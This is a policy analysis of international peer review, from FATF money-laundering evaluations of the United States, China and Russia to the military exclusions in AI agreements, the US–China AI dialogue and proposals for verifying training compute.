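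Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021. It required most small companies to tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, who controlled them or owned at least 25%. FinCEN would keep the names in a database closed to the public. Companies began reporting on 1 January 2024. That March, FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) announced that FATF had raised the US grade on company ownership by two steps, to largely compliant. The underlying analysis, FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2024), covered only the rules and left their effectiveness for the next full evaluation.

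In March 2025, FinCEN exempted all domestic companies and all US citizens and residents, saying it wanted to reduce the burden on legitimate businesses. According to GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the exemption covered over 99% of the companies that previously had to report. GAO recommended that the Treasury find other ways to deal with the risk, but the Treasury disagreed. In August 2026, FinCEN made the exemption permanent and announced plans to delete the information it had collected about Americans. Domestic companies had filed about 15 million reports.

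FATF's assessors visited the United States in March 2026, and FATF published its evaluation on 1 December. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) quotes the findings in detail. FATF called the American system "mature and highly capable" and graded it high or substantial on nine outcomes. The two low grades were for ownership and for the supervision of professions outside finance, such as lawyers, accountants and estate agents. FATF noted that the ownership rules now covered an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year, compared with the 32 million companies originally planned.

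| Date | Event | Grade for ownership law | Grade for results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Full evaluation | Non-compliant | Low |
| January 2021 | Corporate Transparency Act | Non-compliant | Low |
| March 2024 | Follow-up report | Largely compliant | Not assessed |
| March 2025 | Domestic companies exempted | Largely compliant | Not assessed |
| December 2026 | Full evaluation | Partially compliant | Low |

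FATF tightened its ownership standard in 2022 and applied the new version in this round, which may explain part of the fall since 2024. But FATF also criticised the exemption and told the United States to remove it for US citizens and residents. The United States has three years to close the main gaps and must report its progress under enhanced follow-up, which is not the grey list.

The dates are evidence against the view that the evaluation restrained the United States. The government exempted American companies a year before the assessors arrived, when it knew they were coming. It made the exemption permanent after they had left but before FATF's members voted on the grades. After the vote, the Treasury announced that FATF had recognised the effectiveness of the American system. The nine good grades made it easy for the Treasury to present the evaluation as praise.

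### How much the evaluations contributed to the 2021 law

The Corporate Transparency Act is still the best evidence that FATF influenced the United States, because Congress cited FATF's standards. The last of the Act's five reasons for collecting ownership information is to bring the country into line with international rules on money laundering and terrorist financing.

Congress had been considering the idea since 2008, when Senator Carl Levin introduced a bill that would have required states to collect the names of companies' owners. The bill cited FATF's 2006 criticism and its request that the United States fix the problem by July 2008. FATF therefore helped put the subject on the agenda. But the bill failed, as did Levin's later versions. The United States had the same failing grade throughout, so the grade alone cannot explain why Congress acted in 2021 and not in 2009.

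Domestic support for identifying company owners had grown in the meantime. The Panama Papers, a leak of a law firm's files in 2016, showed how the rich and powerful used anonymous companies. Police and prosecutors wanted owners' names for their investigations. Once banks had to identify the owners of their corporate customers, they wanted the government to share the work. The House passed a separate ownership bill by 249 votes to 173 in October 2019. Congress then put the Act in the annual defence bill, which it passed over the veto of President Trump, who had objected to other parts of the bill.

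The Act would probably have been weaker or later without FATF, since Levin used its criticism and Congress cited its standards. But FATF needed American allies, which fits the domestic argument, and other Americans opposed the Act. Small businesses challenged it in court, and a federal judge in Alabama ruled it unconstitutional in the same month that FATF raised the American grade. The Act allowed the Treasury to exempt more kinds of company, so a new administration could remove most of its effect without Congress repealing it.

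### China's slower reform

China joined FATF in 2007, a few months after its first anti-money-laundering law took effect. FATF criticised China that year for leaving lawyers, estate agents and similar professions outside the rules, and repeated the criticism in its next evaluation, published in April 2019.

China's 2019 grades were much worse than the American ones, with four outcomes rated low and another four moderate. Under the rules of that round, nine low or moderate grades, at least two of them low, would have sent China into the process that can lead to the grey list. China avoided that process by one grade. Diplomacy may have helped when FATF's members debated the grades, but the narrow margin alone does not prove that it did.

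FATF raised some of China's grades for its laws in 2020, 2021 and 2022. *China's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing* (FATF, 2022) lists the country as compliant or largely compliant on 31 of the 40 recommendations after the second set of upgrades, up from 22 in 2019. China was still non-compliant on six: both recommendations on ownership, all three on professions outside finance, and one on sanctions to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

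China needed new laws to fix these problems. The central bank published a draft in June 2021, and the legislature passed a revised anti-money-laundering law in November 2024, which took effect on 1 January 2025. The law extended the rules to estate agents, accountants, lawyers and others, strengthened the legal basis for applying UN sanctions, and required companies to report their beneficial owners. Separate regulations had opened an ownership register two months before the law took effect. The United States was dismantling its own ownership register while China was building one.

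The law covers the subjects on which FATF graded China worst, some of which China had left alone since 2007, so FATF plausibly influenced it. The government also had its own reasons to want better financial information, since it was pursuing corrupt officials, online gambling and people who moved savings abroad in breach of its currency controls. The central bank, which drafted the law, gained new powers from it. FATF may have had more influence on what the law covered than on whether China passed one.

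We do not yet know how China will apply the law. FATF last graded China's results in 2019 and will grade them again in China's next full evaluation, part of a round that began in late 2025 and will last nearly six years. The United States earned its 2024 upgrade with a database that it later abandoned, so Chinese upgrades for new rules would also be weak evidence of how China acts in practice.

China may have reformed more because it has more to lose. Its banks need dollar accounts at American banks, while American banks have no similar need for accounts in China. Politics may also explain the difference, since a US president can reverse a predecessor's policy, while China has had the same leader since before the 2019 evaluation. With only two countries to compare, we cannot tell how much each difference matters.

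### Where security fits

FATF also grades subjects close to national security, such as terrorist financing and financial sanctions. If security were the main obstacle to peer pressure, both countries should score worse on these subjects than on company ownership.

| Outcome | United States, 2016 | United States, 2026 | China, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company ownership | Low | Low | Low |
| Prosecuting terrorist financing | High | High or substantial | Substantial |
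| Sanctions and other measures against terrorist financing | High | High or substantial | Low |
| Sanctions against weapons proliferation | High | High or substantial | Low |

The United States does better on the three security subjects than on ownership. American governments already use financial sanctions to put pressure on Iran, North Korea and others, so FATF is asking for something they want to do anyway. China objects to many American sanctions and has been less enthusiastic about the systems that enforce them. Whether a recommendation fits existing government policy explains these grades better than whether it concerns security.

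However, these grades do not refute the argument from security, because a government can cooperate with assessors without exposing much that a rival could use. Assessors ask whether the government freezes terrorists' money, and they do not need to see its weapons or identify its informants.

### Russia on and off the lists

Russia is the only great power that FATF has blacklisted. In June 2000 FATF put it on a list of 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, the predecessor of today's lists. A year later it threatened countermeasures unless Russia passed a serious law by the end of September 2001. President Vladimir Putin signed one in August. FATF took Russia off the list in October 2002 and admitted it as a member in 2003.

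Russia, a great power, met a specific demand shortly before a deadline, but it was unusually weak at the time. It had defaulted on its debts in 1998, wanted foreign investment, and hoped to join the group that was judging it. Putin was also asserting control over Russia's richest businessmen, and a law that let the state monitor large payments was useful for that. The case shows that a listing can help change a great power's law when the country depends on its critics, which is consistent with the argument from power.

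FATF responded more cautiously to the invasion of Ukraine. In 2022 it removed Russia from leadership and advisory roles. On 24 February 2023, the first anniversary of the invasion, it suspended Russia's membership, the first time it had suspended any member. FATF (2026) still lists Russia as suspended. Russia lost its say in FATF's decisions but still had to meet the standards, and it remained in FATF's partner body for Eurasia.

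Ukraine repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia as well, but FATF had not done so by October 2026. Bloomberg reported in May 2023 that Russia had privately warned India and other countries that a listing could damage their cooperation on defence and energy. China, India and Saudi Arabia, all FATF members, had reasons to avoid a break with Moscow.

FATF lists countries for weak controls on dirty money, and it had given Russia fairly good grades in 2019. Russia's supporters could therefore reasonably argue that if members blacklisted it for invading a neighbour, banks might trust the list less as a guide to financial risk. Ukraine replied that Russia's dealings with Iran and North Korea made it a financial risk too. Western governments had already frozen Russian reserves and cut major Russian banks off from the SWIFT payment messaging system, so a listing would have mattered most in countries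 that had not joined the sanctions, and their governments were the least willing to agree to it.

### Rich states and tax havens

The best test of whether rules against anonymous companies work came from *Global Shell Games* (2014), not from FATF. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries, asking for help to set up a company. International standards required the firms to establish who their customers were. Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents.

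Firms in tax havens such as the Cayman Islands followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Firms in poor countries did at least as well as those in rich ones. Firms were no more likely to comply when the researchers' emails mentioned FATF's standards.

The result fits the argument from power. Tax havens depend on foreign customers and had been the main targets of international blacklists since 2000, while the rich countries had written the standards. But the result describes the behavior of firms rather than governments, and a company agent in Nevada who asked for no passport may have been obeying American law, which did not require one. The gap therefore reflects both what governments demanded and how well they enforced it.

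Countries that are not great powers also have weak ownership information. FATF graded Canada only partially compliant on the subject in 2026, according to Legal 500. *MoneyLaundering.com* reported in *Beneficial Ownership Gaps Mar Italy's Otherwise Solid FATF Scorecard* (2026) that Italy had blocked access to its national ownership database, even for the police. Canada and Italy cannot ignore markets as easily as the United States can, but neither was close to a FATF listing, so they had little to fear from a poor grade on one subject.

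Bolivia, which is on the grey list, has faced more pressure than the United States over similar gaps. According to FATF, Bolivia's action plan includes supervising lawyers, accountants and estate agents and punishing companies that break the ownership rules. FATF also listed Bolivia for other weaknesses. Bolivian banks and firms will bear the costs of the listing until the country acts, while American firms bear almost no costs for similar gaps.

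Low grades in poor countries often reflect a lack of money and staff. FATF's president said in October 2026 that 84% of the graded outcomes in the world's least developed countries were low, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. In 2024, FATF changed its listing criteria to focus on its own members, high-income countries and places with large financial sectors. This makes the lists somewhat fairer, but a rich country with good courts and police can still leave one large gap with little risk of being listed.

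### Why the United States let the assessors in

In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that it was leaving 66 international organisations. It stayed in FATF and hosted the assessors two months later. It refused to attend the US human rights review once before that visit and once after it.

The administration may have accepted the FATF evaluation because it feared the penalties for refusing. It may also have expected mostly good grades, as in 2016, whereas the human rights review would have exposed it to hours of criticism from governments it despised.

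The value of FATF membership explains more. Just Security notes that the United States would lose its outsized influence over FATF if it left. It uses that influence to get other governments to track terrorists' money and enforce sanctions. Morse adds that the lists let Washington pressure a country without bearing all the political consequences of acting alone. This administration values these benefits more than anything the Human Rights Council offers.

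The administration could have kept the ownership database until the assessors left if it had feared a low grade. Instead, it dropped the database but stayed in FATF, which suggests that it valued membership much more than it feared FATF's opinion. It accepted a three-week visit and some embarrassment to remain a member, but would not keep a rule that it considered bad for American business.

The United States can therefore keep the exemption and stay in good standing for some time by sending progress reports. Its three-year deadline falls in late 2029, after the next presidential election. If a new administration restores the reporting rules before then, the election will have made the change possible, though FATF's deadline will have given the administration a reason to act quickly.

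## What AI agreements leave out for military and security use

Assessors from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) can grade a government without looking at its weapons. Reviewers of frontier AI would find it harder to leave military matters out, because a company can sell the same model to a hospital and an army. Governments have mostly avoided this problem by excluding security uses from their AI agreements. They discuss military AI in separate forums, where no government has agreed to let others review its conduct.

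### How Washington and Beijing treat frontier AI

Both governments openly treat AI as a source of national power. In July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, in which the president called global technological dominance "a national security imperative". That summer the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four developers of frontier models: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. At the UN in September 2026, Trump said that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else and intended to remain so, according to CNews, a Russian technology site.

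Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a "strategic technology". That August, China's cabinet issued a plan to spread AI through industry, science and government. China's armed forces also buy AI from civilian companies and universities, as the military's published contract notices show.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, citing their military uses. In October 2025 China's commerce ministry announced that it would decide case by case whether to export rare earths for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. AI is strategic to both countries, but their governments have been willing to loosen these controls in exchange for something they want. China suspended its rule for a year under a trade truce, and in December 2025 Trump offered to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US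 government received 25% of the revenue.

The two governments take opposite positions on the UN's role. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel*. In February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote on the panel's 40 members and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay voting with it. The US delegate objected to the UN trying to regulate technologies that "will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

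China and Russia both voted for the panel, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*. China gave up little by voting for it, because the panel only summarises existing research once a year and reviews no government. At the Security Council in September 2026, China called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety, while the United States rejected global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused some major powers of trying to preserve their lead through monopoly, CNews reported. A country that is behind in AI has an interest in rules that slow the leader, so China's call for limits is weak evidence that it would accept a review of its own laboratories.

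### The exclusions clause by clause

The Council of Europe (2024) opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union (EU) signed on the first day, but China had taken no part in the negotiations. Article 3 of the treaty contains three exclusions.

Under paragraph 2, a government "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". It can still choose to do so, but either way it must obey international law and respect its own democratic institutions. According to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the exclusion also covers companies and other bodies that do such work. The treaty still applies to dual-use systems insofar as they are intended for other purposes, and to ordinary police work unless national security is at stake.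 No outside body rules on a government's claim that an activity relates to its security.

Paragraph 3 leaves out research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This research exclusion may matter as much for frontier AI as a security exclusion, because a company can train and test a powerful model for months before releasing it.

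Paragraph 4 is the broadest exclusion: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." It has no conditions, although the drafters noted that other international law still covers military AI.

The treaty includes a mild form of peer review. Each government must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that, but only on what it has done under paragraph 1, which covers AI used by public authorities and private actors. A government can therefore submit a complete report without mentioning its army or intelligence services.

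Nobody needed to lobby hard for the defence exclusion, because the drafters took its wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949, which keeps national defence out of all the organisation's work. It is less clear who asked for the national security clause, since the governments drafted the text in closed sessions. The United States had requested these to avoid revealing its negotiating positions, according to the news site Euractiv.

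The EU's AI Act, which binds companies and public bodies in the EU's 27 member states, has a narrower exclusion in one respect. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems, modified or not, only if people sell or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". If a company sells one system to both hospitals and armies, the Act still applies to the hospital sales, though not to the armies' use. If an army later gives the system to a civilian agency, the Act applies to the agency's use too.

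In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission excluded only systems for military purposes. The member states' governments added defence and national security in their negotiating position of December 2022, and the final law kept both additions. France was among the governments that pressed for this, according to the journalists' group Investigate Europe. The member states could point to the EU's founding treaty, under which national security remains each state's sole responsibility. A draft EU decision published by EU Monitor uses the same provision to limit what the EU may say about security at the Council of Europe's conference.

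At the UN, the two leading AI states wrote the military exclusions themselves. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265 on safe and trustworthy AI, which the United States had drafted. It covers every stage from "pre-design" to decommissioning, but only for systems "in the non-military domain". China's resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI, 78/311, adopted that July, has the same limit. Each government supported the other's text, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote. Neither resolution creates a way to check what governments do.

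In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which governments agreed to create the scientific panel and the Dialogue. They dealt with military AI elsewhere in the same package, in the Pact for the Future, where they promised only to "continue to assess" its risks. When they set the terms for the panel and the Dialogue in 2025, they limited both to non-military AI.

Russia's draft resolution supporting the panel and the Dialogue also expressly excludes military uses. A General Assembly committee approved it in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, over objections from the United States and the EU, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). China voted for it, according to 72news, a Russian news site, which also reported that Russia's UN ambassador saw no reason for further limits on military AI.

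The panel may not study military AI, has no access to secrets and makes no recommendations to individual governments. The United States still voted against it, calling it an overreach of the UN's mandate, which suggests that security is not the only obstacle to review. Separating civilian from military AI may be enough to get China to take part in a UN process, at least one that requires little of it, but it was not enough for this US administration.

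### The separate military track

Governments have discussed military AI at three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. At the first summit, the United States launched a separate Political Declaration, which more than 50 states later endorsed. They promised to have lawyers check military AI, test it, put senior officials in charge of the riskiest uses and publish appropriate information about these steps. An early version also called for human control over nuclear weapons decisions, but the United States removed this provision before other states endorsed the declaration.

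The General Assembly has meanwhile adopted resolutions on military AI in general (79/239 and 80/58) and on its use in nuclear command (80/23).

| Text | United States | China | Russia | Britain and France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | No | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Endorsed | No | No | Endorsed |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Endorsed | No | No | Endorsed |
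| Resolution 79/239, 2024 | For | For | Against | For |
| Resolution 80/58, 2025 | Against | For | Against | For |
| Resolution 80/23 on nuclear command, 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against | Against |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, 2026 | No | No | No | Endorsed |

None of these texts contains a review. The closest is a passage in the 2026 REAIM document that encourages governments to share information on how they oversee military AI "where consistent with national security", as Dawn reported. According to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), an analysis from the Singapore research institute RSIS, the governments left out three recommendations from an expert commission set up through the summits: a permanent forum for dialogue, a network of experts and a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. Resolution 80/58 led to a three-day meeting in Geneva at which states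 could "share perspectives", followed by a factual summary, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

Governments are discussing military AI more, but fewer are endorsing summit agreements on it. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, found that these discussions grew in breadth and depth during 2025. More than 60 states endorsed the 2024 summit document, but only 35 of the 85 at the 2026 summit signed on the day. The list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), kept by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has since grown to 45. The next summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027.

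Power does not explain these results well, since most of the governments that declined to sign on the day were not great powers, and Britain and France signed. According to RSIS, every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on the resolution about nuclear command, including the two that had endorsed every REAIM document. Those two accepted general principles for military AI but not a UN demand about the weapons they rely on most, which fits the argument from security.

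The American votes also changed with the presidency. In 2024 the resolution on military AI passed in committee by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea opposed, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later the United States voted against its successor, which passed the Assembly by 167 to 5, according to the UN. The subject was just as sensitive in 2024, so the new administration's hostility to the UN explains the change better than secrecy does.

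China and the United States have made one promise about military AI directly to each other. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement included no way to verify compliance. A year later, neither government voted for the UN resolution on nuclear command. Each may have preferred a promise to its main rival over a demand from more than a hundred states without nuclear weapons, or may have disliked the resolution's wording.

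Governments have also negotiated over autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. At a conference in November 2026, about 100 countries wanted to regulate weapons that operate with little or no human oversight. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). The members agreed to talk for another two years. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, welcomed the agreement but called it "very unfortunate" that states had failed to review how they were carrying out the treaty.

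### A civilian model with a classified version

Suppose a company in an EU country trains a frontier model, tests it for six months and releases it publicly. A year later, the country's defence ministry licenses a copy. Engineers with security clearances train the copy on classified reports, remove some of its refusals and install it on a closed network, where officers use it to plan operations. Companies already do some of this. In June 2025, Anthropic announced models for US national security agencies that refuse less often when they handle classified material.

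Assume the country has accepted all the instruments above. A reviewer could examine the following:

| Instrument | Training and testing | Public release | Adapting the ministry's copy | Classified use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe treaty | Only if testing could affect rights | The government's report on its measures | Nothing | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | The company's records, once the model is on sale | The model and its documentation | Nothing | Nothing |
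| Resolutions 78/265 and 78/311, Global Digital Compact | Principles apply, but no reviewer | Principles apply, but no reviewer | Nothing | Nothing |
| UN scientific panel and Dialogue | Published research | Published research | Nothing | Nothing |
| REAIM and the Political Declaration | Nothing | Nothing | What the ministry chooses to share | What the ministry chooses to share |
| Resolutions 79/239 and 80/58 | Nothing | Nothing | General discussion | General discussion |

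Only the AI Act gives anyone a right to examine the model itself, and that right belongs to regulators rather than peer reviewers.

Reviewers could still infer some of what the classified version can do from tests of the public model. The ministry's copy starts with the same abilities, so if the public model can help an amateur break into a power company's network, the copy probably can too. But reviewers would not know what the engineers changed, or whether anyone tested the copy again after removing its refusals.

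If the ministry had commissioned the model before training and kept it for itself, there would be no public version to examine, and the exclusions would cover the whole project. A government that wanted to avoid scrutiny could therefore involve the military earlier. But if the ministry later lent its copy to the immigration service to sort asylum applications, both the AI Act and the Council of Europe treaty would normally apply to that use.

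### The case for the exclusions and the critics' reply

Governments have several reasons for keeping military AI out of these agreements. An intelligence agency that explains how it uses a model may help its targets avoid detection. European governments would also be revealing information without getting any from China or Russia in return, since neither is a party to the Council of Europe treaty. Other law, including the rules on the conduct of war, still applies to the excluded uses. Without the exclusions, some governments would probably not have signed, and fewer states would be bound by the rules on civilian AI.

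The United States has argued more broadly, saying in its 2025 *Explanation of vote* on military AI that it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" and warning of centralised control over its "warfighters". It added that its military had been the first to issue a policy on autonomous weapons, and that it welcomed talks outside the UN with other countries. In October 2026 it again told a UN committee that the committee was the wrong place to discuss military superintelligence, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

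Critics reply that the exclusions cover much more than secrets. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security clause a "blanket exemption", which is an overstatement because the treaty partly covers dual-use systems. But "related to" national security is a loose test that a government could apply to border surveillance or monitoring protesters.

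During the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention, CINGO, an association of campaign groups, based its argument on the European Convention on Human Rights in *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023). The human rights convention has no general exclusion for national security. It lets governments restrict some rights for security reasons, but they must show that the restriction is lawful and necessary. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's mass interception of communications had violated the right to privacy because it lacked adequate safeguards. The judges examined who authorised the interception and how officials searched the results, without needing to publish the names of targets.

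The ruling is good evidence that outsiders can assess how a government supervises secret work without exposing the work. Reviewers of military AI could ask whether a ministry retests a model after changing it, who can switch it off and whether an independent official investigates accidents. The United States already publishes its policy on autonomous weapons, so other governments could comment on it without learning anything secret. They would need access to tests and incident records to find out whether the Pentagon follows the policy, and the secrecy objection to giving them that access is much stronger.

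The European example also depends on a court whose authority Britain had accepted, and neither the United States nor China has accepted a comparable court for its security services. They could instead agree to answer questions about supervision in a peer review. The US-led Political Declaration already covers some of these questions, such as testing and the responsibility of senior officials, but China has not endorsed it, and it gives other governments no way to check what a ministry tells them.

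## Ways to keep review effective on the leading AI states

When the United States and China ignored reviews, the procedure usually had a weakness they could exploit, such as a consensus rule, a missing penalty or a lack of inspectors. Governments designing a review of AI could try to avoid these weaknesses. No existing review covers frontier AI in both countries, so most precedents come from trade, accounting, nuclear power and naval operations.

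### Reviews that go ahead regardless

The Universal Periodic Review (UPR) of the United States stopped because nobody would hold it without a US delegation, and China used procedural votes to keep its own record off the agenda. To prevent both, governments could fix the date of each AI review in the founding rules and let expert staff decide what it covers. The staff would write a report from public sources and any answers from the government under review, and the session would take place even if that government sent no delegation.

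The World Trade Organization (WTO) has the best precedent for scheduling reviews. Since 2019 it has reviewed the trade policies of the four largest traders every three years, the next 16 every five years and the rest every seven, with longer gaps possible for the poorest. The four largest are the European Union, counted as one trader, the United States, China and Japan. WTO staff and the government under review each write a report, other members ask questions at two meetings, and the WTO publishes the results. Members may not use the reviews to enforce specific trade obligations, so a government risks little by answering.

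China has gone through nine of these reviews since it joined the WTO in 2001. But in the 2024 review, WTO staff wrote that China had not supplied enough information for a clear picture of its industrial subsidies. So a fixed schedule can get a great power to attend without getting it to disclose what reviewers most want to know.

For AI, governments could rank countries by the computing power in their data centres or by how many models their companies train above some threshold. Three years between reviews would be too long, since leading developers replace their best models more than once in that time. A yearly review of the top two countries would be more useful.

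A great power could still refuse to join. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Other governments could review it anyway, as the Human Rights Committee can. But if both the United States and China refused, the United States would probably get the more damaging report, because its free press, lawsuits and congressional auditors make far more material public than is available on China.

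### Market access in return for inspection

Human rights reviews carry no economic penalty, and banks cannot easily penalise the country that issues the dollar. A country or bloc with a large market could instead require foreign companies to accept inspection before selling there.

The United States similarly pressed China to allow inspections of its auditors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a US regulator, inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. For more than a decade China kept the board's inspectors out, citing sovereignty and state secrets. In 2020 Congress voted to ban trading in a company's shares if the board could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. China signed an agreement in August 2022, and that autumn American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits and found serious deficiencies in seven.

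A great power thus gave up a position it had long defended on security grounds, because its companies wanted American investors. But two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Companies with especially sensitive records may leave a market to avoid inspection.

The EU can now try this with AI. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test for serious risks and reduce them, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents.

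The Commission can demand documents, test a model directly or through independent experts, and ask for access to the model's source code. It can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Suppose an American developer has a turnover of $50 billion a year, 15% of it from the EU. The largest possible fine is $1.5 billion, while leaving the EU would cost it $7.5 billion in sales every year, so it has good reason to let the Commission's experts in. If only 1% of its turnover came from the EU, leaving would cost $500 million a year, and the threat would be much weaker.

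Many Chinese developers have even less to lose, because they publish their models for anyone to download. The Commission can fine such a company but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. When Italy's data protection authority questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, but people could still run DeepSeek's published models on their own computers. The Commission could more easily enforce the law against a Chinese company that sells cloud services in Europe.

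The Commission also examines companies rather than governments. Even where the AI Act's military exemption does not apply, the Commission has much weaker powers over a model that a developer uses only internally. An American laboratory could therefore use its most capable system internally for months before European regulators had a clear right to test it.

Washington can also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Such threats do not always work, as the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion the following month in an advertising case. But forcing a leading AI model off the market would be a harder threat for the Commission to carry out, because it would also hurt European companies that depended on the model.

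### What the US–China dialogue has produced

Reciprocal access would give states a stronger reason to accept review, as it did for arms inspections in Europe. The two leading AI states have begun official talks, but neither has yet agreed to give the other any access.

The United States and China held official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but no second meeting followed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent revived the idea in May 2026 with a narrower aim, which the news site Semafor described as agreeing on practices to keep advanced models away from "nonstate actors". Some sceptics thought a dialogue could backfire. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, considered the scepticism appropriate but supported official talks, because Chinese models would soon match American ones at finding security flaws in software.

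The first session took place during trade negotiations in New York and Washington on 20–23 September 2026. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue, and China's Ministry of Commerce describes it as part of the two countries' trade consultations. The two sides agreed to create a channel to communicate about AI incidents and to meet again by the end of November. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the governments had set the next session for 27 November.

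The two governments describe the dialogue differently. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), while China's state news agency calls it a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The more important difference is over the agenda. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), but China's public summary did not mention testing.

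In an article for the Chinese magazine Caixin (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the dialogue next take up what developers must do before they release a system, especially testing. The dialogue lacks a standard for reviewers to measure both countries against, and an agreed list of these duties would provide one.

The incident channel is the most concrete result, but the governments have explained little about it. The September announcement gave no starting date, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that by mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, how serious an incident must be to warrant using it, or what either side should do after a warning.

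Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The reported agreement is broader than Xi and President Biden's 2024 promise on nuclear weapons, but VOA reported that it appeared in no written statement. China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but gave no specific military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

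It isn't clear what a monitor would look for. A general might approve each target, or approve an operation once and leave an AI system to choose hundreds of targets. In either case, the government could say that a human was involved.

### How the two countries could check each other's computing

Researchers have proposed ways to verify an agreement on AI without handing over the models. Most rely on the fact that training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. The amount of computing available is roughly:

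Total calculations = number of chips × calculations per second × share of time in use × seconds

Inspectors who only count chips could miss a large secret project. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and keeps them busy 40% of the time. In 90 days it can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ calculations. If the operator accounts for 95% of them, the remaining 5% is about 1.6 × 10²⁵, which is enough to train a model above the EU's threshold.

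In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested a way to check what the chips had done. Each chip would occasionally record a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors could rerun short segments of the training to see whether they produced the recorded snapshots. The two countries could do this on computers they both trusted, without the model leaving the building.

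Inspectors could check a random sample of segments instead of repeating the whole run. If a developer had falsified 1% of the segments, inspectors who checked 200 would have an 87% chance of finding at least one false segment. With 50 checks, the chance would be 39%. These checks would not reveal a data centre that the inspectors did not know about, so Shavit also proposed tracking the chips from the factory.

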